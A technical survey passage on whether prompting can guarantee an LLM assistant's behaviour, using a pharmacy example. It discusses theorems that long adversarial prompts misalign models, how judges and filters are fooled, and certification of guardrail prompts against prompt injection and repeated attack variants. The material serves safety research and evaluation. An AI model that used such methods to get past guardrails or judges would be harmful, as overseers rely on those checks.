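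For agreeableness, the estimates were 20 nats per sentence for β, 30 for β′ and 50 for σ². With these values and δ = 0.1, a ten-sentence aligning prompt adds 15 + 3.5 + 1 sentences, or about 20, to the length that Theorem 3.2 guarantees to be enough. Across the reported behaviours, β was between 5 and 20, and log 1/w between 18 and 30. These figures would give the ill-behaved component a weight between one in 66 million and one in ten trillion, yet bring the odds to even within six sentences. The worked example uses a much lower rate of 0.5 nats per sentence.

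The researchers then measured how the chat model changed as its context filled with text in the style of the unwanted behaviour. Its distribution approached that of the fine-tuned copy, with the crossing point on the fitted curve at about three sentences. Replies that they classified by hand changed from good to bad at a similar length, and an aligning prompt delayed this change by about one sentence.

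When Wolf and colleagues repeated the measurement on the version of the model without alignment training, β was five times smaller. They conjecture that RLHF makes unwanted behaviours rarer but also more distinct, so less text is needed to bring them out. They leave the conjecture open, and they tested only two behaviours in one family of models, which isn't enough to settle it.

The curve had the shape the theory predicts, which is some support for the idea of accumulating evidence. But the fine-tuned copy was only a proxy for P₋. The tests also stopped after a handful of sentences and used a model that is now three years old, so they can't show how a current model responds to a long conversation.

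### How much depends on the mixture

In their conference slides, Wolf and colleagues conclude that a language model with frozen weights "can always be misaligned with a sufficiently long prompt", which is much broader than their theorem. They prove this only for models that are mixtures of the required kind, and critics object that the result follows mostly from that assumption. If a model contains a component that is bad after every context, and text can always provide more evidence for that component, then it follows almost immediately that enough text will bring out the bad behaviour.

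The assumption would be false for a model that ignores its context and recommends a dose in one sentence out of a thousand, independently each time. Bad sentences are always possible, and anyone can tell them from good ones, but the probability of two in a row is one in a million. In a mixture with w = 0.001, where P₋ always recommends a dose and P₊ never does, that probability is one in a thousand, because only P₋ can produce the first bad sentence, and it always produces another. The context-blind model therefore can't be written as such a mixture, and no amount of text will change its failure rate.

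A model that ignored its context entirely would not sell, but a real model could depart from the mixture in milder ways. Some sentences in its context might not affect its output. To the extent that training on the hierarchy of instructions works, a customer's sentence also has less effect than the pharmacy's. The model's predictions might also reflect the chance that a character changes partway through a text. Suppose that at every sentence there is a 20% chance that an ill-behaved character gives way to a well-behaved one. The bad character's weight for the next sentence can then never exceed 80%, however much of the earlier text favours that character.

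Wolf and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that a model's training text comes from many sources, so its distribution is a sum over sources, which can always be sorted into a worse-behaved group and a better-behaved one. They also stress that the weights are fixed for whole texts, while the weights for the next sentence depend heavily on the context, as they do in real models. As empirical support, they trained a simple classifier on the internal representations that LLaMA models form of good and bad statements. It distinguished the two with an average accuracy of about 95% over 100 behaviours. They describe the two-component model as one choice that can be analysed and leave its accuracy for real models to future work.

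The theorem needs a component that stays bad after every context, but sorting the sources yields only a group that is worse on average. For example, a forum full of reckless medical advice also has members who tell people to ask a pharmacist. The argument from sources also applies to a model fresh from pretraining, whereas the pharmacy would use one that a developer has since trained to follow instructions. As for the classifier, a model must distinguish good statements from bad ones to refuse the bad ones, so one would expect separate representations whether or not opposing text can sway the model.

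Bigelow and colleagues provide better support, having found a close fit on somewhat newer models. However, they chose most of their tasks because they expected up to 128 examples to bring the behaviour close to 100%. Their results show how behaviour changes when the examples succeed, but provide little evidence about how many behaviours can be changed this way.

The theorems don't prove that some message will make a given deployed model give a dose. They do show that rarity is no protection in itself, because in a mixture a few sentences can be enough to bring out a behaviour with a probability of one in ten trillion. Departing from the mixture is no protection either. In the model whose characters can change, suppose a well-behaved character turns bad with probability 0.001 at each sentence. Even if the aligning prompt has reduced the bad character's weight to 0.000005%, it returns to about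 0.1% one sentence later. If the customer's text loses its influence on a model over time, the pharmacy's text will tend to lose its influence too. To promise something about the model's response to every message, the pharmacy would need a positive reason to believe that the model's resistance doesn't wear down, and neither side of this dispute provides one.

### What would exclude an output

A prompt only shifts probabilities, so something outside the prompt has to set them to zero. In grammar-constrained decoding, the developer writes a formal grammar for the permitted answers. Before sampling each token, the software gives probability zero to every token that no permitted answer could contain at that point, then scales up the rest so that they sum to 1. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08 and the grammar forbids the first, the other three rise to 0.59, 0.27 and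 0.14.

This works for every message, including the most hostile, because the customer's text can change the scores but not the grammar. If the software has no bugs, this is a true worst-case guarantee, but it covers only the form of the answer. If the pharmacy forbade digits, the model could still write "a couple of tablets". To exclude doses by form alone, the pharmacy would have to restrict the assistant to something like a list of 200 approved sentences. Then no message could make the assistant give a dose, but it could say very little and might still pick a sentence that doesn't fit the question.

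Most properties that matter to the pharmacy depend on an answer's meaning, so a judge has to recognise them. With a perfect judge, best-of-n selection, which returns the best of n answers, cuts a 1% failure rate on ordinary questions to one in a million with three draws. It helps much less against a customer who can add text. Theorem 3.4 of Wolf and colleagues shows that selection adds only (log n)/β sentences to the length of text that suffices to cause a failure. In the worked example without an aligning prompt, a single answer reaches a 50% chance of failure after 14 opposing sentences. The best of 10 answers reaches it after 20, the best of 100 after 24, and the best of 1,000 after 29.

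Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, ask how much any method can raise the average reward for a given departure from the original model. Let λ be the price put on that departure, measured by KL divergence. They prove that the best possible gain for a given request is

gain = λ · [KL(original ‖ aligned) + KL(aligned ‖ original)]

Suppose half of a model's answers are acceptable, and acceptable answers earn a reward of 1 while the others earn 0. At λ = 0.5, the ideal method raises the acceptable share from 50% to 88%. The two divergences are 0.43 and 0.33, and half their sum is the gain of 0.38 in average reward. In the paper's experiments on safety and summarisation, best-of-n came close to the ideal gain at every n, while PPO and GRPO, another common training method, fell well short of it.

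Best-of-n is thus nearly optimal when the aligned model can depart only a limited amount from the original. But even the ideal method only rescales the probabilities of answers, so any answer that was possible before remains possible. The limit describes how far alignment can reduce a behaviour on average, and Theorem 3.1 applies when a behaviour is reduced but not removed.

A flawed judge makes matters worse as n grows. Suppose 1% of the answers recommend a dose in a way that the judge mistakes for excellent service and ranks above everything else. A single draw returns such an answer 1% of the time, but the best of 100 draws returns one 63% of the time. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove more generally that the gap between the results from a flawed reward model and those from a perfect one widens with the size of the errors and with the pressure to raise the reward. They also prove that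 averaging several reward models narrows the gap, with the error shrinking in proportion to one over the square root of their number. That result depends on assumptions about the errors, and averaging won't correct a mistake about doses that all the judges share.

Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) make the most ambitious claim for a frozen model in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*. They dismiss prompting as a basis for guarantees because it relies on the prompt writer's skill. Their own method, InferenceGuard, leaves the weights unchanged and controls how the model generates its answer. Each answer starts with a fixed budget, and a cost model assigns each step a harm cost of zero or more. The software tracks the remaining budget as part of the state. If an answer starts with a budget of 10 and has incurred costs of 4 and 3, it has 3 left (ignoring a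 discount factor), and a continuation with a cost of 3 or more uses up the budget.

In the theory, an answer that exhausts its budget receives an infinite penalty. Theorem 2 states that if an optimal way of generating answers exists and its expected penalty is finite, then its answers stay within the budget with probability one. This is because any positive probability of exhausting the budget, however small, would make the expected penalty infinite.

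The guarantee therefore holds only if every request has some answer within the budget and the software finds the optimal way of generating answers. The proofs also require technical conditions on the costs and on how the model's state evolves, and they assume that the internal representation used in the search preserves all the information that matters. "Safe" means that the total cost is within the budget according to the cost model, so if that model fails to detect an indirect recommendation of a dose, the answer counts as safe.

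The working program replaces the infinite penalty with a large number. It samples a limited set of continuations and keeps the most promising ones. Some versions choose them with the help of a small trained network that predicts whether the finished answer will stay within the budget. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the theory doesn't establish how many samples are needed to find a safe answer. On test requests from a public safety data set, 100% of answers stayed within the budget with Beaver-7B, which had already had safety training, and 91.04% did with Alpaca-7B, which had not. About one in eleven Alpaca-7B answers therefore broke a limit that, according to the theorem, is almost surely kept. The requests were not adversarial, and Ji and colleagues leave testing the guarantee against deliberate attacks to future work.

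A separate output filter is simpler. It reads the finished answer and, if it finds a dose, replaces the answer with a fixed message that refers the customer to the pharmacist. Unlike best-of-n selection, it doesn't have to return one of the model's answers, so it still works when every answer the model would give is bad. If the filter looks for exact strings, such as "mg" or the word "tablets", the pharmacy can promise that no customer will ever see those strings, for the same reason that a grammar can exclude them.

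A filter that judges meaning is usually another model and makes its own errors. If the assistant recommends a dose in 1% of its replies and the filter misses 5% of those, customers will see a dose in 0.05% of replies. But testers may have measured that 5% miss rate on blunt recommendations, while the instruction in the system prompt has left mostly oblique ones. If the filter misses 60% of those, customers will see a dose in 0.6% of replies.

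The filter is harder to manipulate when it reads only the assistant's answer, because the customer can then influence it only through what the assistant writes. A filter that is itself a prompted model raises the same doubts as the assistant, and the pharmacy can at best certify its error rate statistically, for answers like those in the test.

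## Can a prompt's failure rate on new inputs be certified?

The pharmacy can certify how often its assistant fails on new questions if they come from the same source as the questions it tested. The method, called distribution-free risk control, counts failures in a sample, so it doesn't require a theory of how the prompt works or a description of what customers usually ask.

The sample is a certification set, a batch of scored examples that were not used to write the prompt. Each answer receives a loss between 0 and 1. For the rule about doses, the loss is 1 if the answer recommends a dose and 0 otherwise. The risk is the average loss over all the inputs the assistant will receive. When every loss is either 0 or 1, the risk is the failure rate. Before looking at the results, the pharmacy chooses a risk level α, say 1%, and a failure level δ, say 5%.

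### From a clean trial to a bound

Suppose the pharmacy draws 300 questions at random from its customers' messages, samples one answer to each and finds no dose. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That is 22% for a failure rate of 0.5%, 4.9% for a rate of 1% and 0.2% for a rate of 2%. Setting the chance equal to δ gives the highest rate that is still compatible with the result:

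p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1.0%

This is the Clopper–Pearson bound for zero failures. For k failures in n trials, the bound is the failure rate at which the probability of seeing k or fewer failures is δ. One failure in 300 gives a bound of 1.6%, and three give 2.6%. The 5% is the chance that the pharmacy's sample contains so few failures that the bound falls below the true rate.

Many test suites are too small to certify a low failure rate. According to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), a common recommendation is to assemble 10 to 50 varied cases that cover edge cases and failure modes. Even if 50 cases were a random sample and all passed, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 5.8%. With ten cases, it would be 26%. Hand-picked cases may be better at finding faults, but they give no bound on the failure rate because they aren't a random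 sample of what customers ask.

### Testing many prompts

The pharmacy will probably try several prompts and keep the best, which makes a lucky result more likely. If 20 prompts all have a true failure rate of 1%, each has a 4.9% chance of producing no failures on 300 questions. If the results were independent, there would be a 63% chance that at least one prompt had no failures, and the pharmacy would wrongly certify that prompt at just under 1%.

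*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice among candidates as a multiple hypothesis testing problem. For each candidate, it uses a p-value to test the hypothesis that the risk exceeds α. For a yes-or-no loss, the p-value is the chance of seeing no more failures than were observed if the failure rate were exactly α. The method then certifies candidates by a rule that keeps the chance of any wrong certificate at or below δ.

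The simplest such rule is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of candidates. With 20 prompts, each is tested at 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the bound on the failure rate of a prompt with no failures on 300 questions rises from 1.0% to 2.0%. The bound holds even though all 20 prompts are tested on the same questions and tend to fail on the same ones.

| Failures in 300 trials | Bound for one prompt fixed in advance | Bound for any of 20 prompts |
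|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 3.9% |

To certify a failure rate of at most 1%, the pharmacy needs 299 clean answers for a single prompt, 597 for each of 20 prompts and 826 for each of 200. The number of questions grows slowly with the number of prompts. Because the certificates all hold at once, the pharmacy may choose any certified prompt, and may use the same data to pick the most helpful one.

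If the pharmacy can say beforehand which prompts are most likely to pass, it can avoid dividing δ by using fixed-sequence testing. It tests the prompts in that order, each at the full 5%, and stops at the first one that does not pass. If its strictest prompt comes first and has no failures, that prompt passes at 1%. If the next one has a single failure, its p-value is 0.20 and testing stops, even if a later prompt has no failures.

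The number of questions also has to be fixed in advance. A pharmacy that keeps adding questions until the bound looks good enough is giving itself extra chances again. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026), a monograph on Learn-then-Test and its extensions, recommends e-values for such cases. An e-value works like the winnings from a series of bets that the risk is below α. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, starts the winnings at 1 and multiplies them after each answer by

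1 + κ(α − loss)

where κ is the stake. The test passes when the winnings reach 1/δ, which is 20 here. With α at 1% and a constant stake of 0.5, each clean answer adds 0.5%, a failure roughly halves the total, and 601 clean answers in a row are enough. The pharmacy can check after every answer, but at this stake it needs about twice as many as in a trial of fixed size.

Graded losses, such as a toxicity score between 0 and 1, need a different p-value. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) gives the simplest one, e^(−2n(α − r)²), which is based on Hoeffding's inequality. Here r is the average loss in the sample, and the formula applies when r is below α. If r is 0.05 on 300 examples and α is 0.10, the p-value is 0.22, too high to certify an average loss below 0.10. The sharper Hoeffding–Bentkus formula that Angelopoulos and colleagues use gives a p-value below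 0.01 for the same data. The difference is largest for rare failures. For the trial with no failures in 300 questions, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 7.1%, while Clopper–Pearson gives 1.0%.

Sometimes no candidate prompt passes, and the method certifies nothing. If every prompt's true failure rate is above α, more data won't help. The remaining option is to withhold some answers, for example with a filter. Kotte shows that if the failure rate is μ, at least a share (μ − α)/(1 − α) of the answers must be withheld to bring the failure rate among the rest down to α. A pharmacy with a 4% failure rate and a 1% target would have to withhold at least 3% of its answers, and more if the filter also withholds good ones.

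### Prompt Risk Control

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024), in *Prompt Risk Control*, apply these ideas to the choice of prompt. They define a risk-controlling prompt set as a selection of prompts for which

Pr[R(p) ≤ α for every prompt p in the set] ≥ 1 − δ

For the mean loss, they use Learn-then-Test. They also bound measures of risk other than the mean.

Suppose that out of 100 answers, 95 have a toxicity of 0.01, four have 0.5 and one has 0.9. The mean is 0.04. The value at risk at 92.5%, the level that 92.5% of answers don't exceed, is 0.01. The conditional value at risk, the average over the worst 7.5% of answers, is 0.39. A prompt that gives one badly toxic answer in twenty would therefore meet a limit on value at risk but could fail a limit on conditional value at risk.

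Zollo and colleagues bound such measures by first computing an upper limit on the whole curve of losses, from lowest to highest. This limit gives a bound on any measure that depends only on the curve, without a further correction for multiple testing. Bounding a second kind of loss as well, such as unhelpfulness, does require a correction.

The framework also covers measures of inequality, so the pharmacy could bound the difference in median loss between men and women, or the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. A Gini coefficient of 0 means that every customer has the same loss, and values near 1 mean that a few customers bear almost all the loss. The coefficient is also 0 when everyone gets equally poor service, so a limit on it needs to be paired with a measure of quality.

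In their main experiment, Zollo and colleagues chose among 20 system prompts for a chatbot built on Flan-T5-XXL (11.3 billion parameters). They required at least 92.5% of answers to have a toxicity score of at most 0.05, with δ at 5%, and used 3,500 queries for certification. An automatic classifier scored toxicity and a reward model scored helpfulness. On held-out queries, the prompt with the highest average reward exceeded the toxicity limit, while the best-rewarded prompt among those that passed certification stayed within it.

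One of these prompts told the chatbot to "provide accurate information, share wisdom, and be friendly". The other emphasized "spreading positivity, sharing knowledge, and being kind". Neither mentions toxicity, and few people would guess from the wording which was safer. When asked how to sabotage a roller coaster, the model suggested a bomb under the first prompt but refused under the second, which was certified. The certificate still allows any level of toxicity in up to 7.5% of answers.

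In another experiment, Falcon 40B Instruct summarized patients' medical questions. With 500 certification examples and a limit of 0.33 on the Gini coefficient, the certified prompt distributed errors more evenly than the prompt with the best score, but its summaries were worse on average. In tests on news summaries, Llama 2 7B had losses of 0.80 to 0.85 out of a maximum of 1, so the bounds were valid but almost uninformative.

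### When the mix of questions changes

Zollo and colleagues extend their bounds to covariate shift, a kind of distribution shift in which the mix of inputs changes but the losses for any given input stay the same. The tester needs scored examples from the old mix and unscored examples from the new one.

Suppose the pharmacy has scored answers to 1,000 questions, 10% of them about children's medicines, and that share now rises to 40%. Questions about children's medicines are now four times as common, and other questions are two thirds as common. These ratios are called importance weights. To get a sample with the new mix, the pharmacy keeps each example with a probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight, 4. It therefore keeps all 100 questions about children's medicines and one in six of the others, or about 150. If all 250 answers are clean, the bound is 1.2%, compared with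 0.3% for the original 1,000.

Nobody knows the weights for real text, so Zollo and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and derive an interval for each weight. If ε is the width of the widest interval, they subtract ε/(1 − ε) from the guaranteed share of answers whose loss is below any given level. When ε is 0.1, they subtract 11 percentage points, which is too much for a pharmacy that wants to certify a 1% failure rate.

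The extension was tested on a shift from ordinary chatbot queries, with 40,000 scored examples, to queries that human testers had written to provoke harmful answers, with 38,961 unscored examples. The measured median toxicity was 0.00083. The unadjusted bound on the median was 0.00078, which was too low. The adjusted bound was 0.01541, which held but was almost 19 times the measured value. The adjusted bound had an overall confidence of 90%, because the weights add their own 5% chance of error.

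### Certifying a prompted judge

In *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026) certify prompts for a filter rather than an assistant. A general-purpose model reads a text and replies BLOCK or ALLOW, following its system prompt. The risk is the missed-attack rate, the share of malicious texts the model allows. Blocking everything would make that rate zero, so they also measure the benign pass rate, the share of harmless texts the model allows. They look for the prompt with the highest benign pass rate among those whose risk is at most α.

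The experiments used four data sets. BIPIA hides instructions in otherwise harmless documents, and Deepset contains direct attempts to manipulate a chatbot. The other two contain chatbot replies that may leak a confidential system prompt or disclose private information. In each data set, 20% of the examples were used for writing prompts, 60% for certification and 20% for a final test.

Their first procedure, CPS, writes and certifies prompts in separate steps. An existing prompt optimiser produces 20 prompts from 20 random resamples of the training examples. CPS then computes a Clopper–Pearson bound for each prompt using the malicious certification examples, with δ at 10% and a Bonferroni correction. It discards prompts whose bound exceeds α and returns the remaining prompt with the highest benign pass rate.

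The size of the certification set largely determines how low a prompt's miss rate on that set must be. For a certificate at α = 10%, a prompt can miss at most 67 of BIPIA's 903 malicious certification examples, or 7.4%. On Deepset, it can miss at most five of 149, or 3.4%. At the pharmacy's level of 1%, it could miss at most one of BIPIA's 903. The guarantee for benign texts is weaker. With 90% confidence, the chosen prompt's pass rate on BIPIA's benign texts is within about 12 percentage points of the best certified prompt's.

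CPS can't return a good prompt if the optimiser never writes one, so the second procedure, CRISP, uses certification results to guide the writing. In each of up to 20 rounds, it takes the certified prompt with the best pass rate and has a model rewrite it to block fewer harmless texts. It also takes the uncertified prompt that misses the fewest attacks and has it rewritten to catch more.

This would invalidate an ordinary certificate, because each new prompt depends on how earlier ones did on the certification set. After enough rounds, the search could find a prompt that suits those particular examples. CRISP limits what the search can learn by using a reusable holdout, a mechanism that restricts access to the certification set:

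- It first computes a bound from the training examples. If this is above α, it rejects the prompt without touching the certification set.
- Otherwise it computes a bound from the certification set. If the training bound is the higher of the two, it releases only the training bound, so the search learns merely that this figure held up.
- If the training bound is not higher, it releases a rounded figure from the certification set and charges the search extra for the information.

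Each check uses up part of δ. The first check may use 0.037 of the total 0.10. If every check succeeds, the second may use 0.009 and the eleventh only 0.0003, so the bounds widen with each check. Deepset has 58 malicious training examples. At α = 10%, CRISP can make at most four checks on Deepset, because after that even a prompt that misses none of the 58 has a training bound above 10%.

The table gives results on the final test for the two data sets of prompt injections, with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini as judges. Each cell shows the missed-attack rate followed by the benign pass rate.

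| Judge and data set | α | CPS | CRISP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, BIPIA | 10% | 6%, 84% | 2%, 58% |
| | 20% | 12%, 86% | 11%, 86% |
| | 30% | 25%, 88% | 20%, 86% |
| GPT-4o-mini, Deepset | 10% | none certified | 2%, 83% |
| | 20% | 5%, 97% | 13%, 95% |
| | 30% | 16%, 96% | 11%, 96% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, BIPIA | 10% | none certified | 1%, 78% |
| | 20% | none certified | 14%, 85% |
| | 30% | 17%, 86% | 18%, 89% |
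| GPT-5.4-mini, Deepset | 10% | none certified | 4%, 94% |
| | 20% | 9%, 99% | 5%, 99% |
| | 30% | 15%, 100% | 9%, 100% |

CRISP certified a prompt in all twelve settings, while CPS certified none in four of them. But CRISP isn't always better. With GPT-4o-mini on BIPIA at α = 10%, its prompt blocked 42% of harmless texts, while the CPS prompt blocked 16%. All of CRISP's prompts at that level missed far fewer attacks than the limit allowed, and some of that caution led them to block more harmless texts.

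On the two data sets of chatbot replies, Jawad and colleagues tested only α = 30%, with GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. For leaked system prompts, CPS missed 21% of violations and passed 78% of harmless replies, while CRISP missed 8% and passed 60%. For private information, CPS missed 15% and passed 97%, while CRISP missed 22% and passed 96%. The short handwritten prompt that the searches started from missed 52% of private-information disclosures.

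Every certified prompt stayed within its limit on the final test. Setting δ to 10% allowed up to two of the 20 prompt-injection certificates to be wrong on average. Jawad and colleagues checked this more directly by redrawing the BIPIA splits 50 times and running CRISP on each. At α = 20%, CRISP certified a prompt in 49 of the 50 runs, and all 49 prompts stayed within the limit on test data. At α = 30%, it certified a prompt in every run, and all 50 stayed within the limit. The missed-attack rate averaged 9% at α = 20% and 15% at α = 30%.

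### What voids the certificate

All these certificates assume that the certification examples are drawn independently from the distribution of inputs the system will receive in use. Repeated messages violate independence. If the pharmacy's 300 questions came from 30 customers who each asked the same thing ten times, it would have only 30 independent trials, and the bound with no failures would be 9.5% instead of 1.0%.

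A certified failure rate may no longer hold when the inputs change. If the assistant fails on 5% of questions about children's medicines and 0.5% of others, its overall failure rate is 0.7% when one question in 20 is about children and 1.9% when three in ten are. Kotte tested certificates for rules that withhold an answer when the model seems unsure, certifying a system on one data set and using it on another. In 16 such tests where the model's error rate on the new data exceeded the target, the error rate among the answers it still gave also exceeded the target 14 times.

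Changing the model also voids the certificate, even if the prompt stays the same. The handwritten prompt that Jawad and colleagues started from missed 60% of BIPIA's attacks with GPT-4o-mini and 38% with GPT-5.4-mini. On Deepset, the newer model did worse, missing 35% compared with 29% for the older one. A pharmacy that rents its model therefore has to certify the prompt again whenever the provider replaces the model, and the pharmacy may not always know when that happens.

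An attacker who can try repeatedly doesn't draw messages from any fixed distribution. If each attempt had an independent 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of 40 got through would be 98.5%. Jawad and colleagues took 30 attacks from BIPIA, wrote many variants of each and counted an attack as successful if any variant got through. With a prompt from an optimiser that maximised only accuracy, 80% of attacks succeeded within 40 attempts. With CRISP's prompt for α = 10%, at most 7% succeeded within 100 attempts.

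The gap between the prompts is large, but 7% is only two of the 30 attacks. Even for these variants, the 95% Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the failure rate is about 20%, and a determined attacker would write new ones after seeing which failed. Jawad and colleagues treat the experiment as a check on robustness and do not claim that it certifies a failure rate.

### From verdicts to open-ended text

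CPS and CRISP certify prompts for a judge that gives one of two verdicts. Once people have labelled each input in the certification set with the correct verdict, a computer can score any number of prompts on it. But an assistant that writes free text gives different answers under each prompt, so testing 20 prompts on 300 questions means someone has to score 6,000 answers.

Automatic scoring reduces the work, but the bound then applies only to the scorer's outputs, as with an LLM judge. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) certifies the settings of a generation process rather than the prompt. The process checks each claim as the model writes it, and goes back to try again if a guardrail model, a classifier trained to recognise unsafe text, flags the claim. The paper defines the risk of an answer as one minus the guardrail model's score for "safe".

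Jawad and colleagues have the judge always pick its most likely token and leave random sampling to future work. For a fixed set of prompts, the Clopper–Pearson bound still holds with random sampling if the pharmacy draws each question independently and samples one answer to it, because every trial then fails with the same average probability. Ten answers to each of 30 questions would not count as 300 independent trials. Zollo and colleagues add that the temperature in the test must match the temperature used in deployment.

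Conversations need more care because what a customer writes next depends on what the assistant has just said. Messages written to an older assistant may therefore differ from those customers will write to one with the new prompt. The pharmacy could treat a whole conversation as one trial and count it as a failure if any reply recommends a dose. To certify that at most 1% of conversations fail, it would then need about 300 conversations between the new assistant and real customers, with no failures. If it instead certified that at most 1% of single replies recommend a dose, the chance of a failure in a ten-reply conversation could be as high as 10%.

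## Does a prompt tuned on a few examples keep its score?

Scored examples set aside for certification can't be used to improve the prompt. If the pharmacy has only 100 scored questions, it may prefer to tune the prompt on all of them and rely on its score on those same questions. That score is usually too high, because the pharmacy chose the prompt for doing well on those questions.

### How a search selects luck

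Suppose the pharmacy compares 20 prompts on 16 questions, and each prompt would handle 80% of customers' questions well. A single prompt has a 14% chance of getting at least 15 of the 16 right. If the prompts' results were independent, the best of the 20 would have a 95% chance of doing so. The pharmacy would then expect that prompt to handle at least 94% of customers' questions well, but it would handle only 80%. With 256 questions, the best prompt would typically score about 85%, much closer to the true 80%.

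Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and it doesn't depend on training a model. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that it occurs whenever researchers compare alternatives on the same labelled data, even when the alternatives are versions of a questionnaire.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much selection scores overstated held-out accuracy when small Qwen models rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, and a program kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of selection examples. Hu and Tang then scored the final instruction on 600 held-out examples. The final selection score was 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy with 16 selection examples, and 1 to 5 points above with 256. In related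 runs where they scored every candidate on held-out examples, only 4 to 39% of rewrites after the first round improved on the current instruction, so many worthless rewrites could win by luck.

They found the same problem in GEPA, an optimiser that has a model study a prompt's failures and rewrite it. With 16 validation examples, GEPA's own scores rose by 38.8 points on TREC, a question-sorting task, while the held-out gain was 19.2. On a set of banking queries, GEPA's scores rose by 18.8 points and the held-out gain was 1.2. On school mathematics, GEPA's scores rose by 6.2 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.9.

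Other papers report varying results for tuned prompts on new examples. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026), 17 optimised prompts gained an average of 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 on test examples. In *MAGE* (2026), prompts that GEPA had tuned on 30 examples scored 34.0% on a 50-question test, far below the starting prompt's 62.4%. A small set can also hide differences between prompts. *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026) describes two prompts that each got 16 of 24 development examples right but were more than 8 points apart on 120 held-out ones.

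An inflated score can lead a developer to deploy the wrong prompt. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, tuned prompts for eleven models on questions in mathematics and law. One of the models, Yi-1.5, scored 19.6% on mathematics with its default prompt. The best tuned prompt appeared to raise this to 21.4%, but the corrected estimate for the tuned prompts was 19.3%, slightly worse than the default. That estimate averages over a shortlist of tuned prompts, so part of the gap between 21.4% and 19.3% comes from averaging.

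Scoring on fresh examples removes the bias. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 examples that the search had not used, the reported gain was right on average, and its typical error fell from 15.5 points to 5.7. That error is still as large as many of the gains people hope to measure.

### Charging for improbable prompts

PAC-Bayes theory offers a bound that needs no fresh examples. Like the Bonferroni correction, it divides δ among the candidates, but it lets the shares differ. An optimiser may write any of an astronomical number of prompts, so equal shares would be too small to be useful. Before looking at the examples, the developer gives every possible prompt a prior probability, with the probabilities summing to one. More probable prompts get larger shares of δ.

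By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a prompt's true error rate exceeds its error rate on m independent examples by more than t is at most e^(−2mt²). If h is a prompt with prior probability P(h), setting this chance equal to P(h) · δ gives

t = √((−log P(h) + log(1/δ)) / 2m)

The shares add up to δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the limit holds for every possible prompt at once, including the one the search returns. It doesn't matter how many prompts the optimiser tried or how it used their scores.

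The standard PAC-Bayes bound is slightly looser because it also covers systems that pick a prompt at random each time. Let R(h) be the true error rate and r(h) the error rate on the m examples. For a single chosen prompt, the bound is

R(h) ≤ r(h) + √((C(h) + log(m/δ)) / 2m), where C(h) = −log P(h)

C(h) is the complexity of the prompt, in nats. A language model can supply the prior, because it gives a probability to any text. A token with a probability of one in 20 adds 3 nats, so a prompt of ten such tokens has a complexity of 30. With 160 examples and δ = 0.1, the margin added to the measured error rate is √((30 + 7.4)/320), or 0.34. With 5,000 examples it is √((30 + 10.8)/10,000), or 0.06.

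With only 16 examples, the margin exceeds 1, and the bound is useless because no error rate can be higher than 100%. The formula therefore gives no guarantee for Hu and Tang's loops at that size.

### Near-tight bounds with plentiful data

*Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applied almost the same formula to image classifiers built on CLIP, a model that compares a picture with a short text for each class and picks the closest match. The search extended each class's text one token at a time, keeping the token that gave the lowest error on the training images. The prior came from a separate language model, LLaMA-7B, and δ was set to 1%.

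On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the tuned prompts had a training error of 2.3%, a test error of 2.8% and a bound of 6.3%. For handwritten prompts on ImageNet, a much harder set, the test error was 25.6% and the bound 31.9%. These bounds are unusually tight. Earlier bounds of this type for ImageNet classifiers applied to the network's weights and were above 90% unless their priors also used data.

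When the search had only 20 images per class from CIFAR-10, the test error was 13.8% and the bound was 63.4%. Both CIFAR-10 bounds imply a total complexity of about 140 nats for the ten prompts, so the difference comes almost entirely from having 200 images instead of 50,000. The language model's prior lowered both bounds. If every token had been treated as equally likely, they would have been 12.8% with 50,000 images and 167.5% with 200.

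Akinwande and colleagues also gave some of the training images random labels. The prompt search couldn't memorise these labels the way a large network can, and training and test accuracy fell together as the share of random labels rose. This fits with the limits on what a prompt can make a fixed model do. Even nonsensical prompts could score well. One set built from dictionary words, including "froggery" and "horsemonger", had a test error of 3.3%.

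The bound assumes that CLIP was trained without the images used to tune the prompts. Akinwande and colleagues couldn't check this because CLIP's training data are not public, and they acknowledge that the bounds might not be formally valid if CLIP had seen those images. They also stress that the theory takes CLIP's abilities as given. It explains why a prompt that works on the tuning images should work on similar ones, but not why a good prompt exists for CLIP.

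### Hate speech with 160 examples

Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, tried to get useful bounds from the amounts of data that prompt writers usually have. They used Gemini 2.0 Flash to decide whether online comments from the ETHOS data set were hate speech. They made the prior more informative by putting text in front of the prompt when computing the prompt's probability. For the prior they called "informative", this text described the task as finding classification labels for hate speech detection. For another prior, they used a long text tuned to make successful prompts from an earlier run more probable.

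They then ran an automatic optimiser for 200 steps, usually setting it to minimise the bound instead of the training error. This table shows the bounds Madras and colleagues recalculated as if every prompt had been tested on 160 examples, with δ at 10%.

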